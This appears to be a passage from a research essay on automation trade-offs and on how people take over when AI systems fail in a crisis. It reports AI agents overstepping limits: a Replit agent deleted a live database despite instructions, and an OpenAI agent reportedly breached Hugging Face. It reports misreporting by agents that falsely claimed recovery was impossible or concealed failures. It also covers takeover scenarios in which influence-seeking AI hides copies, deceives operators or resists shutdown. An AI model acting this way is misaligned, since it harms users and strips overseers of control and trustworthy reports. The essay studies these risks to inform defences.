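Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published the main evidence for the claim in 2014. They combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation on tasks such as air traffic control and process control. The participants were students in 14 of the experiments.

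The experiments used different measures, and few reported effect sizes. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. They treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings, for each experiment and averaged the results. Tau is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it gets worse with every step, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

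| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Below 0.001 |
| Main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 | 0.04 |
| Second task after the automation broke down | 3 | 0 | Not tested |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
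| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

More automation tended to go with better performance while it worked and worse performance after it failed, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But the results varied a lot. Performance after a failure declined with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that measured it, and situation awareness rose with more automation in two of the 11 that measured it.

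Tau measures the consistency of the change in performance, not its size. An average of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%, and even a tau of −1 could come from small differences if they were statistically significant. The meta-analysis supports the direction of the effect, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how many seconds heavier automation would add to a takeover.

### The step from giving information to choosing actions

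The trade-off looked stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose actions. The average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues thought choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so people lose more of that awareness when the system chooses for them. They recommended keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would be a serious concern.

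This is the meta-analysis's most useful result for designers, but the −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments appear to have supplied a figure for the main task after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and both came from a research group that included Onnasch and Manzey. The meta-analysts also identified this boundary after seeing the data, while looking at several other factors that might explain why the experiments differed. The boundary is a good hypothesis with a plausible explanation, but it needs independent tests.

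Even if heavier automation makes takeovers worse, it can still be safer overall. Suppose people make 1,000 serious errors in a million operations with a lightly automated system and 100 with a heavily automated one, and each system also breaks down 100 times. If people fail to recover from 20% of the breakdowns with light automation and 50% with heavy automation, serious errors and failed recoveries total 1,020 with light automation and 150 with heavy. With these figures, heavy automation would lose its advantage only if breakdowns became about 30 times as common in both systems.

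### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict performance in the other. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the lumberjack effect with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant.

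Eight crews of three worked with a computerised system that guided them through operating procedures. Each crew used it manually and at three degrees of automation. In each scenario, the crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the valves that relieve pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to block the flow. The crew then had to deal with the same fault twice more, during a separate disturbance and after an automatic reactor shutdown. If the crew was slow to act, the plant could lose coolant and cool too quickly.

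More automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they handled the failure. Their situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. But the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation.

### Whether the experiment was a fair test

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the main defenders of the lumberjack effect, did not accept this as a refutation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), they objected that a valve had failed while the automated procedure system kept working. A working aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance. They would have expected the test to make the system disappear or recommend the wrong steps.

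This objection is strong but not decisive. With the valve stuck, the automation could not go on to its next step, so the crews had to take over part of its work. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a later paper by Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), used three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. To an operator, it may matter little whether the fault is in the automation or in the equipment it depends on. Still, an aid that stops at a visible fault is easier to deal with than one that gives false advice.

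The measure of situation awareness is a weaker part of the experiment. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to remember an isolated event. That reduces the concern about memory, but it does not show that the operators knew the state of the plant when the automation failed. The reported rise in awareness is therefore poor evidence against the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis also measured awareness loosely, counting some operator errors as indirect signs of poor awareness.

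Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the analysis's statistical power at 0.94, a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter in an emergency.

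Repetition may also have made the failure less surprising, because every crew dealt with a stuck valve in all four scenarios. Jamieson and Skraaning said that crews still varied a lot in how long they took to find the remedy, and that some never found it. The task had not become trivial, but the later failures are probably weak evidence of how crews would respond to the first failure in years of reliable service.

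Wickens and colleagues also wanted to give more weight to the operators' own opinions, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that those opinions reflected unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation. Another possibility is that the crews found the takeover harder and made up for it with extra effort, which performance scores would not show. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the proposed trade-off.

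These details reflect a disagreement about what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a general law that should appear in any realistic setting. Its defenders treat it as probabilistic, and say that training, competing tasks and display design change how likely a bad takeover is. The defenders' version is more plausible but harder to disprove, because they can attribute almost any negative result to one of those factors.

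### Other tests with realistic tasks

Other experiments have not settled the dispute. In Tao (2021), operators using highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant performed well with a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell. These results are closer to the meta-analysis, and the drop in awareness is the opposite of what Jamieson and Skraaning found.

In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Jamieson and Skraaning also cited a 2009 experiment by Calhoun and colleagues on unmanned aircraft as evidence against the lumberjack effect. It had only six participants, who tended to respond more slowly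 to unreliable automation with more automation (p = 0.16). Neither result is strong evidence for the effect or good evidence against it.

### Skill loss among endoscopists who used AI

None of these experiments can show whether professionals lose skill after months of using automation. A 2025 Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offers more direct evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists looking for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The four centres in the study had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

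The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period.

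The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Workload is a serious possibility, because the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The increase could have left the doctors tired or short of time. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

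Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is better than their unaided rate in the same period but worse than their unaided rate before AI arrived. This could reflect a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for, but it could also reflect a change in workload or patients that lowered detection in every examination.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise adenomas. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built on that much practice. They may instead have come to rely on the highlighting and searched less actively without it. A person might correct that habit quickly, whereas rebuilding a lost skill takes practice. A better test would be to randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then measure how well both groups perform unaided.

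The system in Poland directed the doctors' attention and left the decision to them. Heavier automation might discourage thinking more. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI often replaces human analysis when it is supposed to support it, which risks turning the decision-maker into a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. Their argument is consistent with the meta-analysis, but it is not evidence that professionals lose skill.

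### Where the evidence supports the claim

The case for the lumberjack effect is strongest for people who have recently learned a task, use automation that helps them choose actions, and then lose it completely. For professionals the effect is plausible but unproven. Licensed crews have procedures, colleagues and regular training to fall back on, and the nuclear experiment suggests these can be enough when the fault is visible and the automation is not misleading. Design may also help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes the principle that operators should be able to see directly what automation is doing and what its goal is. A system designed this way could do more of the work without leaving its operators so far out of the loop.

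Researchers know less about failures in which the automation keeps running on false information, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Kanaan and Donmez classified the automation failures in driving research and found only two studies that used failures arising from the wider system, such as faulty sensor data. In most of the studies, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode of operation. When automation runs on false information, people may first have to work out that it is wrong, whereas after a complete loss of automation they know they have to take over.

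Bainbridge worried about operators who have lost practice and then face a sudden failure. In most of the laboratory experiments, participants faced a sudden failure but had no long-practised skill to lose. The Polish endoscopists may have lost some skill, but they knew in advance when they would be working without AI. No one yet knows how much worse a takeover becomes when lost practice and sudden failure occur together.

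## What the evidence predicts when AI systems fail during a crisis

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a scenario in which a whole society suddenly loses automation it depends on during an emergency. Christiano argued that as AI systems do more of the world's work, society could reach a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. He expected an unrecoverable failure to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would make a few systems misbehave, and their failures would enlarge the disturbance, pushing more systems further from the conditions they were trained for. Fear and the breakdown of normal incentives would then cause widespread human failures.

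For this to happen, AI systems must already run essential services, tend to fail under the same conditions, and do work that people can't do without them. Christiano also assumes that training has produced some systems that try to expand their own influence. These systems would behave well while that gained them influence, and stop once society could no longer recover from their failure. He considers this the main difference from an ordinary accident, because people would still have to deal with these systems afterwards.

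The essay is an argument without measurements, and Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is necessarily highly unlikely. The evidence from cockpits and cars is relevant only to the part about how well people take over from failed automation when they are already busy, not to whether AI systems will come to seek influence.

### How a crisis can make two failures coincide

Many safety plans rely on layers of protection, so that people can step in if an AI system fails. Dung and Mai (2025) examined this strategy for techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, and point out that its success depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. An invented example shows how much a crisis could matter.

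Suppose that in any given period an AI system has a 0.01 probability of failing and its supervisors have a 0.05 probability of being unable to take over. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or on average once in 2,000 periods.

Now suppose that 1% of periods are crises. In a crisis, the probability of AI failure rises to 0.3 and the probability of a failed takeover rises to 0.5. The overall rates stay at 0.01 and 0.05, so both probabilities must be slightly lower than average in calm periods:

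- Crises contribute 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 to the overall rate of AI failure. The other 0.007 comes from calm periods, which are 99% of the total, so the rate in calm periods is 0.007 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.0071.
- Crises contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the overall rate of failed takeovers. The other 0.045 comes from calm periods, so the rate there is 0.045 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.0455.

If the two failures are independent within each type of period, their joint probability is:

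| | Share of periods | AI failure | Failed takeover | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| Calm | 0.99 | 0.0071 | 0.0455 | 0.0003 |
| Total | | | | 0.0018 |

The total is about 3.6 times the original 0.0005, although neither overall rate has changed. More than 80% of the double failures occur in the 1% of periods that are crises.

The example also shows how ordinary testing could mislead a company. In calm periods, its staff would fail about 4.5% of takeover drills. But 30% of real AI failures happen in crises, so staff would fail to take over in about 18% of all real failures (0.0018 ÷ 0.01). Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate expected loss as the probability of an AI failure, times the probability of harm given that failure and the level of automation, times the expected severity of the harm. The formula is sound, but an analyst who estimated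 the probability of harm from drills in calm periods would get far too low a figure.

The increase depends on both probabilities rising together. If people were equally likely to fail in a crisis and on a calm day, the joint probability would return to 0.0005. For the same reason, preparing for crises helps most. In the example, halving the chance of a failed takeover during crises would prevent about 41% of the double failures, compared with about 9% for halving it in calm periods.

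Nobody has real values for these probabilities. The San Francisco power cut makes a positive correlation plausible but doesn't show how large it is. The example may also be too optimistic because it treats the failures as independent within a crisis. AI failures can overload the people who have to take over, as the cars' requests did.

### Plans for stopping an AI system

Most of the work on responding to AI emergencies dates from 2025 and 2026. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists several frameworks from research organisations such as RAND and proposes another for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

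He separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, many AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene. For such cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that engineers set up in advance, like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and may adapt to whatever people try. Here he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, from isolating the system to shutting down networks, data centres and, in the extreme, the power supply.

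Circuit breakers fit Bainbridge's conclusion that failures unfolding within seconds need a reliable automated response. But once a circuit breaker stops the system, somebody has to do the work it was doing. The stop also turns a failure that people might not notice into an obvious and sudden loss of service. If a hospital, a port and a power company all depend on the system, staff at all three have to take over at once. Gruetzemacher recognises this danger and wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies in advance, partly so that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown.

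His framework leaves out detecting an incident and verifying that it is real. He calls both crucial, but says a response should work even if people do them badly. That may be possible for automatic stops, but it seems harder for measures that officials have to authorise, because they must first believe that something is wrong.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) makes more ordinary recommendations. An AI company could restrict access to a dangerous model, and its computing suppliers could cut off the hardware. Companies could also vet outside experts before an emergency, hold blame-free reviews afterwards, and regularly run tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. These proposals are sensible, but neither work reports an exercise in which people had to carry them out under pressure, so their benefit is untested. Boeing's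 experience with the 737 MAX is a reason to check whether people can respond as planned.

### Late detection, with more surprise than startle

Three labels indicate how well each prediction transfers from aircraft and cars to AI systems in a crisis. "Supported" means evidence from AI systems in use agrees with the evidence from aircraft or cars. "Plausible" means the same cause probably operates in AI systems, but most of the evidence comes from other settings. "Untested" means nobody has made the observation that would settle the question.

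A supervisor is likely to be slow to notice an AI failure that develops gradually or silently, because nothing prompts a closer look. Many current AI products are agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human involvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users who must approve step after step may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

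Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, so they chose evidence that supports their case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but its evidence includes the 2014 meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect and an experiment from 1995, so it mostly applies older findings to AI.

A real incident is better evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's technology broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only several days after the intrusion had ended, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. This incident and the drivers who failed to respond to silent failures both support the prediction that people will detect AI failures late.

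A delay matters more if one error leads to others. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although it had already found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected code that contained the step. An agent can treat a false claim like this as a fact in its later work.

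Yan and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes model, in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors:

rate of errors now = baseline rate + the sum of the contributions from all past errors

Each error contributes less as it gets older. In an invented example, if every error directly caused an average of 0.5 more errors, one initial error would lead to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two errors in total. If closer checking reduced that average to 0.25, the total would fall to about 1.3.

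The researchers tested whether an agent's past errors help to predict its later ones. They fitted the model to some of the data and tested it on the rest, which included 78 coding sessions with 52 errors. It predicted the errors better than a similar model that ignored past errors. The same was true in a separate set of 950 test runs, although those records had no timings, so the researchers could predict only whether each decision would fail.

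These results are exploratory. The researchers selected the coding sessions and classified the errors provisionally. Errors might also cluster because part of a task is difficult, without one causing the next. The researchers' method for deciding when to take over assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly. They acknowledge that slow detection could let errors accumulate before anyone steps in, but they did not model this delay.

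Supervisors who discover such a failure should be surprised more often than startled, because a false sentence in a report makes no noise and poses no immediate physical threat. The closest match among the simulated flight events is the display that silently went blank, which pilots rated much higher on surprise than on startle. This part of the prediction is plausible, but no study has measured either reaction in people supervising AI agents. It also applies only to the AI failure, since the explosion or earthquake that started the crisis could startle the same people moments earlier.

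### Confident advice from a partly failed system

Suppose an AI system directing ambulances during a flood loses its live road data. If it stops, the dispatchers know they have to find routes themselves. If it keeps using an old map, it may send an ambulance down a flooded road, and that instruction will look just like the correct ones it gave earlier. Continued advice is therefore likely to mislead the dispatchers more than a complete stop would.

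People tend to follow bad advice from machines. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. On Air France 447, the pilots may have relied too heavily on the flight director bars when they reappeared. Language models add another difficulty because they can express a false answer as fluently as a true one. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

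An AI agent can also mislead people about the damage it has done. Yan and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A user who believed the report would have had no reason to try to recover the data.

None of this evidence directly compares wrong advice with no advice. In the closest experiment, air traffic controllers tended to do worse with an unreliable aid than without one. The difference was not statistically significant, so the prediction is plausible but unconfirmed.

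Switching off a partly failed system is not always the better choice. Suppose an ambulance dispatch system has lost some of its data and is now right in 70 cases out of 100, while the dispatchers would be right in 85 on their own. Dispatchers who never reject good advice would do better with the system only if they corrected more than half of its 30 errors. An experienced dispatcher who knows the district might manage that, but a replacement from another city probably would not. A system that marked the advice affected by the missing data would help both dispatchers.

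### Reports of symptoms without causes

On Air France 447, the ECAM displayed the effects of the blocked probes but not the cause. AI agents could create the same problem, especially if they work in groups. One agent might collect data, another plan and a third carry out the plan. If the first passes on a false figure, the others can each do their part correctly and still produce a harmful result. The military study describes such an arrangement, in which every part of the output is valid on its own. A supervisor might see late deliveries, rejected payments and an empty warehouse, with nothing to show that one false figure caused them all.

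Asking the system for an explanation may not solve the problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even simple questions, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, can be impossible to answer in practice. They also cite studies in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A convincing but false explanation could be worse than none because it gives the supervisor a reason to stop looking for the real cause. The crew near Brisbane similarly lost time by blaming the autopilot twice.

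Courtney Nash's study of public software incident reports also found that people were still central to understanding what had gone wrong and to recovering from it. Automation could play several, often competing, roles in the same incident. But the reports leave out incidents that companies kept private, and they do not show how much faster engineers would have been if a message had named the cause.

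People would plausibly take longer to diagnose an AI system's failure if they weren't told its cause. Even in aviation, researchers have not tested this by giving two groups of crews the same failure and telling only one group the cause. People can also sometimes take over before they have diagnosed the failure. The first Lion Air crew, for example, stopped MCAS without knowing what it was. In an emergency, a message that identifies a safe action may be more useful than one that explains the fault.

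### Time, staff and a working basic service

The evidence supports the prediction that spare time and staff help, although neither is enough by itself. More time should help because people can use it to replace a wrong understanding of the situation and correct their mistakes. In the simulator study of silent failures, drivers kept part of any extra time as a safety margin. More staff should help when many small problems arrive at once, as they did for Waymo's remote agents. But extra time has little value if nobody has noticed the failure, and extra staff need access to the controls and a way to divide up the work.

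Keeping a basic service running could provide some of that time. On Qantas 32, the autopilot flew the aircraft while the crew worked through the failures. The equivalent for an AI system might be a reduced mode that still answers simple questions or displays records but takes no new actions. In the flood, the ambulance system could stop choosing routes and still show the dispatchers where every ambulance was.

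Few AI products seem to offer anything like this. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 documented incidents in which people had trouble with AI agents. What people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was set up rather than on the underlying model. Users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, but few interfaces provided them, so people often had to choose between leaving a faulty agent in charge and losing its help altogether. Because the study covers documented incidents, it cannot show how common such failures are.

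In a model by Yan and colleagues, a human can direct the work with AI assistance or let the AI work alone, with a penalty for switching between the two. In simulations, a learned policy that switched modes based on recent errors scored better than staying in either mode throughout. The simulated human was reliable and saw every error in time, so the result cannot show how an overloaded person would manage the switch.

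No one has tested whether a reduced service helps during an AI failure, and it could do harm if people mistook it for the full service.

### Does startle fade too quickly to matter?

The laboratory estimates suggest that startle impairs thinking for about a minute at most, while people might spend hours taking over from a failed AI system. This is a good reason to doubt that startle will dominate such a takeover. Startle could matter if an operator had only seconds to act, or if a first reaction did lasting damage, as the pilot's initial pull on the sidestick may have done on Air France 447. In most other AI failures, it will probably wear off before people make the important decisions.

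The predictions about late detection, misleading advice and slow diagnosis do not depend on startle, because a wrong frame, a long queue or stress can outlast it. Christiano's claim about widespread human failures is untested, because it concerns fear and broken incentives, which the startle experiments did not study.

### Do institutions have more people and time than a cockpit?

Aviation accidents may make the outlook seem too bleak for a slow failure in one organisation. A hospital or a government can call in rested staff, consult specialists and wait for better information, none of which two pilots over the Atlantic could do. The software incidents that Nash studied also support this objection, since people diagnosed and repaired failures that automation had not prevented.

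The advantage shrinks when many organisations need help at once. The specialists one company has vetted may already be working for another, and the staff who could replace a tired team may be caught in the flood themselves. Some tasks must also be done quickly, however large the institution. A health service with thousands of employees still has only minutes to get an ambulance to someone whose heart has stopped.

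People may also depend on AI to understand what is happening. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and make most trades. People in that world rely on other AI systems for information and strategic advice when they act in these areas. If those systems shared a fault, many officials could be misled in the same way. Skill loss would make the error harder for them to notice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires.

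The effect of an AI failure during a crisis depends on local conditions. A hospital with paper records, trained staff and an advisory system from a different supplier has real protection. No published exercise shows how many organisations could keep working this way while their AI systems were down.

### AI systems that work against their operators

Aircraft automation does not pursue goals against the pilots. MCAS came closest to appearing to, but it followed a fixed rule and could not hide its effects, wait until the crew was busy or find a way around the cut-out switches.

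Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system trying to undermine human control could leave dormant copies on other devices, deceive the people trying to remove it, or restart once they relaxed their restrictions. He cites laboratory research in which AI systems schemed or resisted shutdown. Those experiments make the concern reasonable, but they do not show that a system could do this across a society during a crisis.

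Given this objection, the aviation evidence applies mainly to accidental failures. These could account for the early part of Christiano's cascade, when a shock pushes systems outside the conditions they were trained for. The evidence is much weaker for systems that seek influence. People would probably still notice late and struggle to understand what was happening, but remedies that work against a fault could fail against an opponent. For example, a warning from the system that its advice is unreliable would help people deal with a fault, but a deceptive system would have no reason to give one. Extra time to respond might help such a system as much as it helps people.

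An incident may also be hard to classify while it is happening. If an agent deletes a record, its supervisors may not know whether it made a mistake or was hiding something. They might restart an agent they should have isolated, or shut down a vital service over a simple bug.

### Results that would count against the predictions

The following results from exercises or real incidents would count against each prediction:

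| Prediction | Label | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice silent or gradual AI failures late | Supported | In unannounced exercises, teams notice silent failures about as quickly as announced ones |
| These failures cause surprise more often than startle | Plausible | Supervisors questioned soon afterwards report startle as often as surprise |
| Confident advice from a partly failed system misleads more than a complete stop | Plausible | Teams assigned at random to a system that gives some wrong advice choose wrong actions no more often than teams whose system stops |
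| Missing causes slow diagnosis | Plausible | Teams that receive only symptoms find the fault as quickly as teams that also receive the cause |
| Spare time and staff help | Supported | Waiting times and failed takeovers stay the same when teams have more of either |
| A working basic service helps | Untested | Teams with a reduced service do no better than teams with no service |
| AI failures and failed takeovers coincide more often in crises | Plausible | Incident records show that takeovers fail equally often in crises and in calm periods |
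| Fear causes widespread human failures that make the crisis worse | Untested | In several large emergencies with AI failures, frightened staff and the public keep essential services going about as well as in comparable emergencies without them |

A result would count only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that mattered in practice. The nuclear experiment with eight crews shows how easily people can dispute a negative result. One good outcome would not be enough either, just as thirteen safe flights did not show that pilots could handle a loss of airspeed.

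Tabletop simulations cannot test most of these predictions because participants already know that there is an emergency, and a silent failure makes that hard to recognize. A better exercise would begin without warning during normal work, using a safe copy of the system, with a supervisor ready to stop the test. The team would also have other urgent tasks and would lose any AI tools that the same fault would disable. The team's first attempt would be the most informative, since drivers in the simulator studies were faster the second time.

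Incident reports would be more useful if they gave separate times for the first harmful action, the first visible sign, when somebody recognised the problem and when people regained control. They should also record how many staff were on duty, how much other work they had and what information they received from the AI system. Companies would need to report successful takeovers as well as failures, because failures alone cannot show how often people succeed.

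There may never be enough data about the largest crises. Christiano warned that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may see no medium-sized ones before a large one. Exercises can partly fill that gap by combining faults that have so far occurred separately, such as a power cut and a system that gives false advice.
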